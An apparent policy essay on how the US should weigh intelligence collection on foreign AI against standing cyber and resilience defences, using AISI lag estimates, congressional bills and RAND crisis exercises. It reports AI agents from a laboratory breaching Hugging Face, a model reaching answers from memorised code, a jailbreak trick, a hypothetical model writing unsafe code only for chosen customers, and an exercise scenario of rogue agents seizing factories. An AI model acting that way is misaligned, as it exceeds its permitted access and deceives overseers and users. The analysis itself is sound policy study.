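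R1 was a commercial surprise, however, and a warning about a foreign cyber weapon might be far more useful. Bick and Potter give the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the summer of 2021 Vladimir Putin published a long essay denying that Russians and Ukrainians were separate peoples. The essay alarmed American officials, but it took specific, secret intelligence on Moscow's plans, obtained that autumn, to convince them that he would invade. Public signs about a foreign AI programme may likewise make officials suspicious without persuading them to spend money.

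### Proposals since the release

The Cipher Brief mainly proposes a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. It would grow out of a small office under the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The centre would analyse secret and public information on foreign technology, plan what to collect, and deal with companies. This could help with analysis and attention by making one office responsible for noticing developments like DeepSeek. But the quality of its work would depend on its staff, and it would recruit from the same small group of technical experts with security clearances that defensive teams need.

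A second proposal is for net assessments, which compare both sides' strengths and weaknesses instead of describing the rival alone. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint long-range judgments, would brief Congress and the public on them every year. Making that comparison in 2024 might have forced someone to ask how far America's lead depended on better chips. But an annual assessment is slow for this subject. If one had been finished just before DeepSeek's November preview, the next would still have been almost a year away when R1 came out.

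The Cipher Brief also argues that analysts should be able to talk to American companies more freely. They face onerous hurdles because the agencies treat such conversations as foreign intelligence collection. Easier contact would cost little, and engineers at OpenAI could judge R1's methods better than most officials. But companies also have an interest in how Washington sees the race, so an official who hears from one laboratory that it is months ahead should check with others.

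Bick and Potter propose that the agencies map the networks of firms, investors, universities and technical experts behind Chinese technology, and combine the maps with human sources and intercepted messages. Such a map might have shown that a hedge fund with its own supply of chips was hiring AI researchers. It would also generate many false leads, so its value would depend on how easily analysts could dismiss them.

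Warner also thinks that the agencies concentrate too much on traditional targets. He said they had seriously expanded spying on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology only in the previous two or three years, and that Britain, the Netherlands and France had publicly expressed reluctance to share intelligence with the United States. If he is right, Washington could improve its collection by repairing those relationships, which may cost less than gathering the same intelligence without them.

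### What Congress has put into its bills

Each year, the intelligence authorization act sets rules for the intelligence agencies and authorises their spending. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has eleven sections under the heading of AI. Most concern how American agencies use AI, and none of their titles mentions new collection on foreign laboratories. The most relevant provisions are listed below, and the last comes from a different part of the bill.

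| Section | What it would do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 701 | The National Security Agency (NSA) would share intelligence about foreign theft and misuse with American AI developers that serve the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon | Three-year pilot, starting within 180 days of enactment |
| 708 | Government researchers would study how hostile AI systems could exploit the agencies' own systems | Starts within 90 days of enactment, if money is available |
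| 709 | The National Intelligence Council would assess the risks of exporting advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | At least 90 days before an export licence |
| 303 | The director of national intelligence would close the Foreign Languages Program | Within 90 days of enactment |

Section 701 addresses the one response that six months' notice might have made possible. It defines threat information to include attempts to extract a model's abilities in order to copy them. An agency that learned of such an attempt could tell the company, which could then block it. The section would therefore make intelligence collection more useful without expanding it.

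Section 709 addresses the objection that better reports may go unread by tying a report to a decision, which gives it a reader and a deadline. However, the same analysts might have to write a comprehensive assessment for every licence, leaving them less time to look for surprises. Section 303 could make matters worse by closing a programme meant to improve the agencies' language skills. If reading Chinese papers and job advertisements is among the cheapest ways to follow Chinese AI, the closure makes little sense as a saving unless individual agencies make up for it.

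The bill's spending figures for intelligence activities are in a classified schedule, so the committee may have added money for collection on foreign AI without saying so. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, that version would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, and would strengthen open-source intelligence work. The money is mostly for using AI to collect intelligence, which may or may not improve collection on foreign AI.

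The Senate committee approved its bill by 14 votes to 3, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. It sent the bill to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. Congress often passes the intelligence act as part of the annual defence bill, as it did for fiscal 2025. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

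A separate House spending bill would order the State Department to review China's AI, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities*. The department would name the leading Chinese companies, compare Chinese and American systems, and report on China's progress towards AI that does research and improves itself without human help. It would measure that progress with independent, public benchmarks, which outsiders can normally run only on models they can use. The review could therefore miss self-improving AI, the advance Congress fears most, if a laboratory kept the model private.

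The department would also have 180 days from enactment to complete the review, and the draft still had to pass the House and the Senate when The Star described it. Congress was behind with other spending bills too. A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of the defence spending bill for the same fiscal year is dated 15 November 2026, six weeks after that year began. If the State Department bill became law at the end of December, the report would be due in late June 2027.

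### What military shopping lists reveal

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows how much an outsider can learn without spies. The researchers studied more than 9,000 notices in which the Chinese military asked companies in 2023 and 2024 to bid for AI-related work. They used keywords and a small commercial language model to find and translate the notices, then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese.

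Chinese military buyers wanted software to help commanders choose targets, tools to detect American ships and submarines, and systems to make and detect deepfakes. In one notice, they requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the contracts were small, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the military is experimenting quickly and does not expect every project to work.

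In some notices, military buyers asked for DeepSeek's models. The collection ends in December 2024, so these requests came before R1 was released. They were a better sign than an office lease, because a customer with money had chosen DeepSeek over other companies. But Probasco and colleagues published their study in February 2026, more than a year after the surprise. An agency reading the same notices every week could have found this lead before the surprise, at little cost.

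The notices show what the military wanted but not what it received. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the projects worked or whether any unit adopted them. Classified contracts are missing, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. The notices are also no longer online. The study does not explain why, but public sources can disappear at any time, so a government that relies on them should save copies and have another way to collect the information.

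### Testing models after release

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so American officials can test them without stealing anything. DeepSeek's faults began to appear almost at once. The security firm Wiz reported an exposed DeepSeek database nine days after R1's release, and the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek's model offered information on bioweapons and self-harm. An August 2025 letter from Senator Young's office (2025) to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cites both reports. *Sen. Budd, Senate Colleagues Urge Secretary Lutnick to Probe DeepSeek AI's Connections*, from Senator Ted Budd's office, also includes a request that the department review the threats from other Chinese open-source models.

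The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. It found that the best American models did better on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

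These results are useful to a hospital choosing software, and they corrected the impression that DeepSeek had caught up. But they came too late to serve as a warning, because R1 had been public for more than eight months. The newest of the three models, V3.1, had been out for only about six weeks, which suggests that testing can be quick once a team and its tests are in place. Such a team is a standing defence that also improves the government's knowledge of foreign AI.

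Congress has since set aside $10 million for fiscal 2026 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they trail American ones. That is less than 2 per cent of the $568 million the Senate's intelligence bill would authorise for one management account under the director of national intelligence.

The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. A model might, for example, write safe code in every test and unsafe code only for a particular kind of customer. Testers with intelligence about a developer's intentions would know which behaviours to test for.

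### Hidden models and the risk of provocation

Outsiders cannot test or benchmark a model that its owner has not released. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec said in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China operates such models.

Supporters of more collection can reply that this is what secret sources are for. An insider at a laboratory may know of a result months before the public does. Open sources can also narrow the search, since armies adopt new technology largely in public view. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks. A small team could use a hidden model against foreign networks without buying anything in public, and if no insider talked, the attack might be the first sign. A government needs defences against that threat that work without advance warning, however much it spends on collection.

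Spying on laboratories also carries a risk beyond its financial cost. If China discovered an American agent inside an AI company, it might move the company's work into secret facilities or conclude that Washington was preparing to sabotage it. Chinese leaders are already suspicious. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, accused foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to gather sensitive Chinese data. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reported in *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر* that he also called Anthropic's Mythos and a cyber model from OpenAI grave risks to China's critical infrastructure, and urged independence in key technologies such as advanced chips.

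Chen was complaining about American models and about spying in general, so his article does not show that collection on laboratories would make China race harder. A lack of intelligence can also be provocative, because it can lead to the kind of misreading Mitre warned about. Reading procurement notices and testing published models carries little risk of provoking China, which is a reason to pay for both before recruiting another agent. The House spending draft includes money for work on ways to verify future international agreements on AI. If both governments accepted verification, it could provide some of the same information with less danger of a crisis, but only about the activities the agreement covered.

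## Cyber-capable AI in 2026 and the time defenders had

A government that cannot see inside a foreign laboratory can still watch the laboratories in its own country or an ally's. If American companies lead and Chinese companies reach the same level after a fairly steady delay, tests of American models also indicate what Chinese models will be able to do some months later. This warning is nearly free for governments that test American models for safety, because they don't need to recruit agents to get it. The delay, or capability lag, determines how much warning they get. In 2026, several public tests measured this lag for cyberattacks, and defenders could compare it with the time they needed for repairs.

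### What the British tests found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out two months earlier and averaged 16 steps.

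AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* soon reported better results. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulated network, which no model had completed before.

With only ten attempts each, luck could explain much of the difference between the two versions. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in another quarter. The average number of steps is less affected by luck. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. It could not say whether the model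 would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it should have worried anyone planning defences, because a second company had reached about the same level within the same month.

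### How far behind the Chinese models were

In July, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which are available only through their developers. It compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models that had scored about the same, and measured the time between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

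The lower end of the headline range comes from 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before. The upper end comes from the 32-step simulated attack, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse on that test than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders, so its lag there was longer than the range. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

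AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also said the results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The second caution matters more to a planner because the lag is the time Chinese developers took to match American models from November and February, and the models that frightened people came out later, in April.

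Other estimates support the first caution, because a planner who took a general lag as the lag in cyberattacks could be wrong by several months. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, so the general lag seemed to be growing slightly while AISI's cyber lag was shrinking. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December 2025 and similar in cyber ability to one from February 2026. By that measure, it was about six months behind in general and four months behind in cyber. CAISI also put DeepSeek's V4 eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

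Two stronger Chinese models followed. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It therefore lagged by a little over three months in finishing the attack at all and by about five months in typical performance. The best American models had by then reached 28.5 steps on average.

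Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reasons to stress the danger, but the result did not flatter its own model. On a wider set of cyber tests, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

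| Chinese model | Measure | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack, distance reached | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32-step attack, average steps | About 5 months | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32-step attack, first completion | Just over 3 months | UK AISI and CAISI |
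| GLM-5.3 | Turning browser flaws into attacks | About 4 months | Anthropic |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Some of these scores may reflect memory as much as skill. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. Code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen the same thing in closed models, so it is hard to tell whether memory makes the lag look shorter or longer. In Irregular's simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate tests that may have differed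 in difficulty.

### Working back from the repair time

Suppose the lag is five months and the operators of a country's critical systems need nine months to repair them. The operators then have to start work four months before the American laboratory reports the new ability. The latest safe starting date is the date of that report, plus the lag, minus the repair time. The table shows how this date changes.

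| Repair time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 5 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months after the report | 4 months after | 6 months after |
| 6 months | 2 months before the report | 1 month before | 1 month after |
| 9 months | 5 months before the report | 4 months before | 2 months before |

Operators can therefore wait for news from the home laboratory before starting any repair that takes less time than the lag. For anything slower, they must have a standing defence or begin work on a forecast. The lag can also change. An operator who planned in 2025 for an eight-month lag and six-month repairs had two months to spare, but with a five-month lag the same repairs would finish a month late.

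Nine months is an assumption, and no single repair time fits a whole country. Installing an update on an office computer takes minutes, but a hospital may first have to test it against its medical equipment, and a power company may have to wait until it can shut a plant down. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one critic's point that a hospital cannot adapt in the week it takes a ransomware gang to change tactics.

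In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release. This happened even though Mozilla updates Firefox often and mostly automatically. Users of software that has to be updated by hand are likely to be exposed for much longer.

In December 2025, four months before the Mythos announcement, OpenAI warned that some of its coming models might be able to help with complex intrusions. Its models' scores on one kind of hacking exercise had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. An operator who believed the warning and began nine months of repairs at once would have finished around September 2026, some weeks after Kimi K3 appeared. An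 operator who waited for the Mythos announcement would not have finished until January 2027.

Forecasts of this kind usually get the timing wrong, though not the direction. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete four times out of five, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it cannot tell whether progress has sped up for good, partly because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. An official relying on the November estimate would have expected more time than defenders had.

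AISI recommended regular updates, strict control over who can log in, and good records of network activity. These measures are worth taking even if the forecast is wrong, so a government can start them on a rough one. It needs more confidence in the forecast date before starting costly work that has no other benefit.

Cheaper warning does not change the cost model's result much. If $100 million of tests on domestic models could replace the $1 billion of collection in the invented example, the hit rate at which warning matches standing defence would fall from 0.63 to about 0.57. Systems that take nine months to repair would lower the hit rate that warning actually achieves.

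### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic gave some defenders a head start by offering Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as limited to a few major technology companies, and Epoch AI values it at more than $100 million. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who tested the model for Anthropic, say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that its skill at building complete attacks was one of the main reasons for the restriction. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company hoped that developers, researchers and governments would find and fix flaws before people with the next generation of models found them.

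OpenAI had been preparing a trusted-access programme for defenders since at least December 2025, along with Aardvark, a tool that looks for flaws in code and suggests fixes. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said it would use a programme called Daybreak to widen access to the model and loosen the cyber safeguards for those admitted. The generally available version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

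Early access works best for companies that write widely used software, because one repair by the maker protects millions of customers, but only after they install it. Epoch's Firefox result suggests a further problem, since a published fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. If defenders with powerful models publish many more fixes, customers who are slow to install them could be in more danger for a while. A government paying for early access should therefore also pay to get updates installed faster, which may do more good than the early access. It cannot learn how many hospitals have installed the fixes from announcements about who has access to a model.

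Z.ai also gave defenders some time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, with vetted security partners taking part in the testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable cyber models. Two weeks is long enough to repair a browser but adds little to a nine-month programme. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards.

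Governments were slower than the companies. AISI published its first Mythos results in April, but the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies did not issue their joint warning until June. Kimi K3 appeared within seven weeks of that warning. The agencies' advice to prepare for attacks within months was sound, and a minister may pay more attention to five allied agencies than to a technical blog post. But anyone who waited for the warning had already lost much of the lead time.

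The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives some idea of how quickly a skilled victim can respond. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's own agents between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. It may have noticed the intrusion earlier, so it detected the attack at most three days after it ended. OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, which shows that such models can help defenders too.

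Most hospitals and water companies have less capable staff than Hugging Face, so they would probably take longer to respond. Responding within days depends on having people already at work who have access to the systems and the authority to shut them down.

The attack also came from an American laboratory. Officials who treat progress at home as five months' warning of a foreign threat may overlook the immediate risk from the domestic model itself.

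### When progress at home gives no warning

The method assumes that the foreign laboratory is behind. An average lag of six months can hide a single task on which a Chinese model is level or ahead, and an attacker needs only one useful ability. GLM-5.3, which came four months after Mythos Preview and nearly tied it on ExploitBench, shows how much the gap can vary. Planners should therefore use the shortest lag among the dangerous tasks they know about, which in the table above is just over three months. If a Chinese laboratory led on one of those tasks, testing American models would give no warning.

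Release dates can also mislead. Suppose an American company publishes a model two months after it first works, and a Chinese company waits five months to publish a similar one. If the Chinese release comes five months after the American release, the Chinese model first worked only two months after the American one. A model can also improve considerably without a new public release, as the change in Mythos Preview's results between two versions shows.

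Copying shortens the lag but makes the warning more dependable, because a model cannot be copied before it exists. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond. Nobody has confirmed the claim. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 trailed so far on cyber tasks. That would make sense if the models it learned from had refused to answer dangerous questions, but the evidence is thin.

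Theft of a model's weights is worse, because it immediately gives the thief the same ability as the model's owner. If the theft happens before the model's release, the attacker may have it before most defenders know it exists. Security at American laboratories is therefore itself a standing defence, since it preserves the lead time that other defences depend on.

A foreign laboratory might also reach a similar ability by a different technical route and at a different price. AISI estimates that one run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Officials could have used tests of American models to predict roughly what the Chinese models would be able to do, but not how cheap some attacks would become. A cheaper model allows many more people to attack, so a defence that can handle a few well-funded opponents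 may not be enough.

Each of these failures gives intelligence collectors something specific to look for. If public tests already give a rough lag, collectors can concentrate on evidence that it is wrong instead of following every Chinese laboratory's progress. Such evidence could be a stolen model, an unusually strong one in private use, or a Chinese result that no American company has matched. This is a narrower task than predicting China's next breakthrough and may need fewer analysts. When collectors find such evidence, however, they will often have less than five months' warning.

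## What crisis exercises and resilience plans say to buy

Tests of AI models show what an attacker could do, but not what officials would lack during an attack. RAND researchers have tried to find that out by simulating crises and noting what participants ask for. In a "Day After AGI" exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the most senior US security officials. They hear a briefing, debate the options and recommend a course of action to the president. The scenario then changes, usually for the worse, and they have to advise again.

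This kind of exercise predates modern AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes one that was run six times between January and June 1995, in which players faced an information-warfare crisis during a fictional conflict that set Iran against the United States and its allies.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain why RAND revived this kind of crisis exercise for AI. They doubt that Washington will manage AGI mainly through policies made in advance and expect policy to develop from one crisis to the next, so they want to know which tools a government would wish it already had. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported that the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play.

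### Three invented crises

Predd and colleagues describe six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in which American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. Players had to judge whether China's timetable was possible and whether the American company's claim was true. They mainly asked for a government that understood frontier AI at home and abroad, and a settled way for it to work with AI companies. They also wanted a quick way to assess whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage, because players who expected one wanted much more aggressive action.

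RAND ran the crisis exercise Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025, with 50 participants in all. It begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. An unknown attacker has struck self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. A week later in the scenario, players learn that the attack came from AI agents, programs that act on their own, and that no one controls them. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

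*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a crisis exercise with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. One of their main debates was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Concentrating on people would require much more intelligence, because someone would have to find them first.

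Girven named another scenario, Cyber Surprise, as the subject of a later report.

### What the players wished for

The table sorts the main wishes by the kind of spending they imply. Smith and colleagues usually state how many of their four runs included a given wish, while the summaries of the other two scenarios only rank the wishes by importance or list them.

| Wish | Scenario | How often | Kind of spending |
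|---|---|---|---|
| Backups for critical services such as finance, food and health care | Robot Insurgency | All 4 runs | Standing defence |
| Communications that still work after a breach | Robot Insurgency | 1 of 4 runs | Standing defence |
| Biological surveillance and early warning | Viral Uplift | Highest priority over 10 runs | Standing defence |
| Power to shut down selected machines and networks | Robot Insurgency | All 4 runs | Mostly surge capacity |
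| Plans for working with other countries, including a back channel to China | Robot Insurgency | All 4 runs | Surge capacity |
| Means of attacking the rogue agents | Robot Insurgency | All 4 runs | Surge capacity |
| Plans for developing AI defences during an attack | Robot Insurgency | All 4 runs | Surge capacity |
| Plans for informing the public | Robot Insurgency | 2 of 4 runs | Surge capacity |
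| Fast analysis of who launched an attack | Robot Insurgency | All 4 runs | Partly collection |
| Understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad | Two Moonshots | A main theme of 6 runs | Mostly collection |
| Monitoring of weapons proliferation, and more intelligence | Viral Uplift | Listed without a count | Collection |

Four of the six wishes that came up in every run of Robot Insurgency were for surge capacity, partly because plans are easy to ask for. But players also had practical reasons. They wanted to turn off infected robots without turning off everything else, and found that they didn't know which machines were in use, who could stop them or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. A government could provide much of this knowledge cheaply with a list of owners, a set of agreements and clear legal powers. Physical shutdown switches inside the machines would cost more, and in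 two runs players worried about what the switches would mean for security and civil rights.

Biological surveillance gives warning, as intelligence does, but it is a standing defence. A health agency has to run it all the time to detect diseases that are already spreading, whether the virus came from a foreign laboratory, an accident or an animal. The agency learns nothing about foreign AI from it, but can start other defences sooner. If an official counted it as intelligence, the Viral Uplift players would seem to have put intelligence first, and the money might go to the wrong agency.

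The players' wish for fast attribution is the best evidence in the exercises for spending on intelligence. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war and that the government would have to deter further action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. A government can't do all of these together, and the wrong choice could start a war. In the cost model, information is valuable when it changes what a government does, and here it would change whether the government confronts China or works with it.

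But this kind of intelligence comes after the attack, so it gives no time to prepare for the first one. It also depends on earlier work, because analysts who had already studied Chinese AI agents would have a better chance of recognising one or ruling it out. Players thought the necessary experts worked mostly at private companies, so the government might do better to arrange their help in advance than to build a separate team.

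### What the exercises leave open

The scenarios largely determined what players asked for. Two Moonshots opens with an intelligence report, and its players wanted better intelligence. Robot Insurgency opens with failing power and water systems, and its players wanted backups. The counts show which needs each crisis brings to mind, and how consistently it does so with different players. Two Moonshots was run six times and Robot Insurgency four, but that doesn't make understanding foreign AI more important than having a spare power system.

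The scenario in Robot Insurgency is also invented. Its agents can seize factories within a week, and a government that thought this impossible might want very different tools. The scenario's week of confusion now looks like a reasonable guess, because OpenAI needed days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face breach, more than a year after RAND wrote the scenario. But Hugging Face remained in business and nobody died, so the breach supports the demand for attribution much more than the demand for weapons against rogue agents.

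RAND chose the participants, partly for their knowledge of AI or their interest in it. Of the 50 people in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and 15 of those were junior. Seventeen had served or were serving in government, but 11 of them were in the fourth run. The third run had one government official and 11 analysts. Agreement across all four runs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since many players probably read the same papers and know each other's views. Notetakers also recorded wishes that were only implied in discussion, which adds some uncertainty.

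Later exercises have used more serving officials. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet members in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. Officials know better than analysts which orders an agency could carry out, but they may also be more inclined to ask for things their own departments would run.

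Players in the American exercises had no budget. In Robot Insurgency, their ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can burn out electronics over a wide area, including those the government is trying to save. The players did not have to consider what each option would cost or what it would replace, as a finance minister would.

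The scenarios supply the warning themselves, which matters most for the choice between defence and collection. In Two Moonshots, the agencies have already discovered a decision made inside the Chinese Communist Party, along with its budget and deadline. In Robot Insurgency, the players get the correct attribution after a week, whatever they have done. The exercises therefore provide no evidence about the hit rate. The players also never face a false alarm in Robot Insurgency or Viral Uplift, because the threat is always real.

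RAND defends the exercises as a way to find neglected problems, and they do this well. It is useful to learn during an exercise, rather than a crisis, that nobody has a list of machines to switch off. Smith and colleagues also propose a better test, in which future players could either attribute the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those groups could show which advantage leads to better decisions. The test would be more useful still if each group had the same budget and a price list, and if in some runs the warning were false or never came.

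### Plans that need little warning

Other researchers assume that warning will fail, or at least that governments should not depend on it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (April 2026) borrow an idea from Cold War nuclear planners, who wanted forces that could ride out a first strike and still retaliate. A government with such forces had less need to launch on an uncertain warning. In the AI version, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is for the country to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and to keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

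The two parts of this strategy depend on intelligence to very different degrees. A second data centre in another region helps against sabotage, fire or flood even if its owner doesn't know what a rival is building. But nobody can design a counter to an AI-enabled weapon without some idea of what the weapon does. Frelinger and Mueller describe rival military capabilities as evolving rapidly, so such counters will probably need constant revision. A government that adopted the Rideout strategy could therefore spend less on predicting when a breakthrough would come, but would still have to pay to find out what it made possible.

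Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes resilience as an alternative to threats of sabotage. He is answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed a deterrence system called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each great power would be ready to disable a rival's AI project if the rival seemed close to dominance. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence would also have to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each government would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough that it might not recognise, and would have a strong reason to act too soon.

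He would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience. That includes dispersing, concealing and hardening AI infrastructure, making computer security much stronger, training the public and preparing to run essential services at a reduced level. An attacker that can't expect to disable the country has less reason to attack.

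Mazarr also wants the "maximum possible knowledge" of AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and expects intelligence on AI to become more important than reporting on rival armed forces. But his plan would do less damage than the sabotage plan if the intelligence were wrong. A false report that China was close to superintelligence might lead to an attack under mutual sabotage, whereas under his plan it might lead only to some unnecessary spending on networks.

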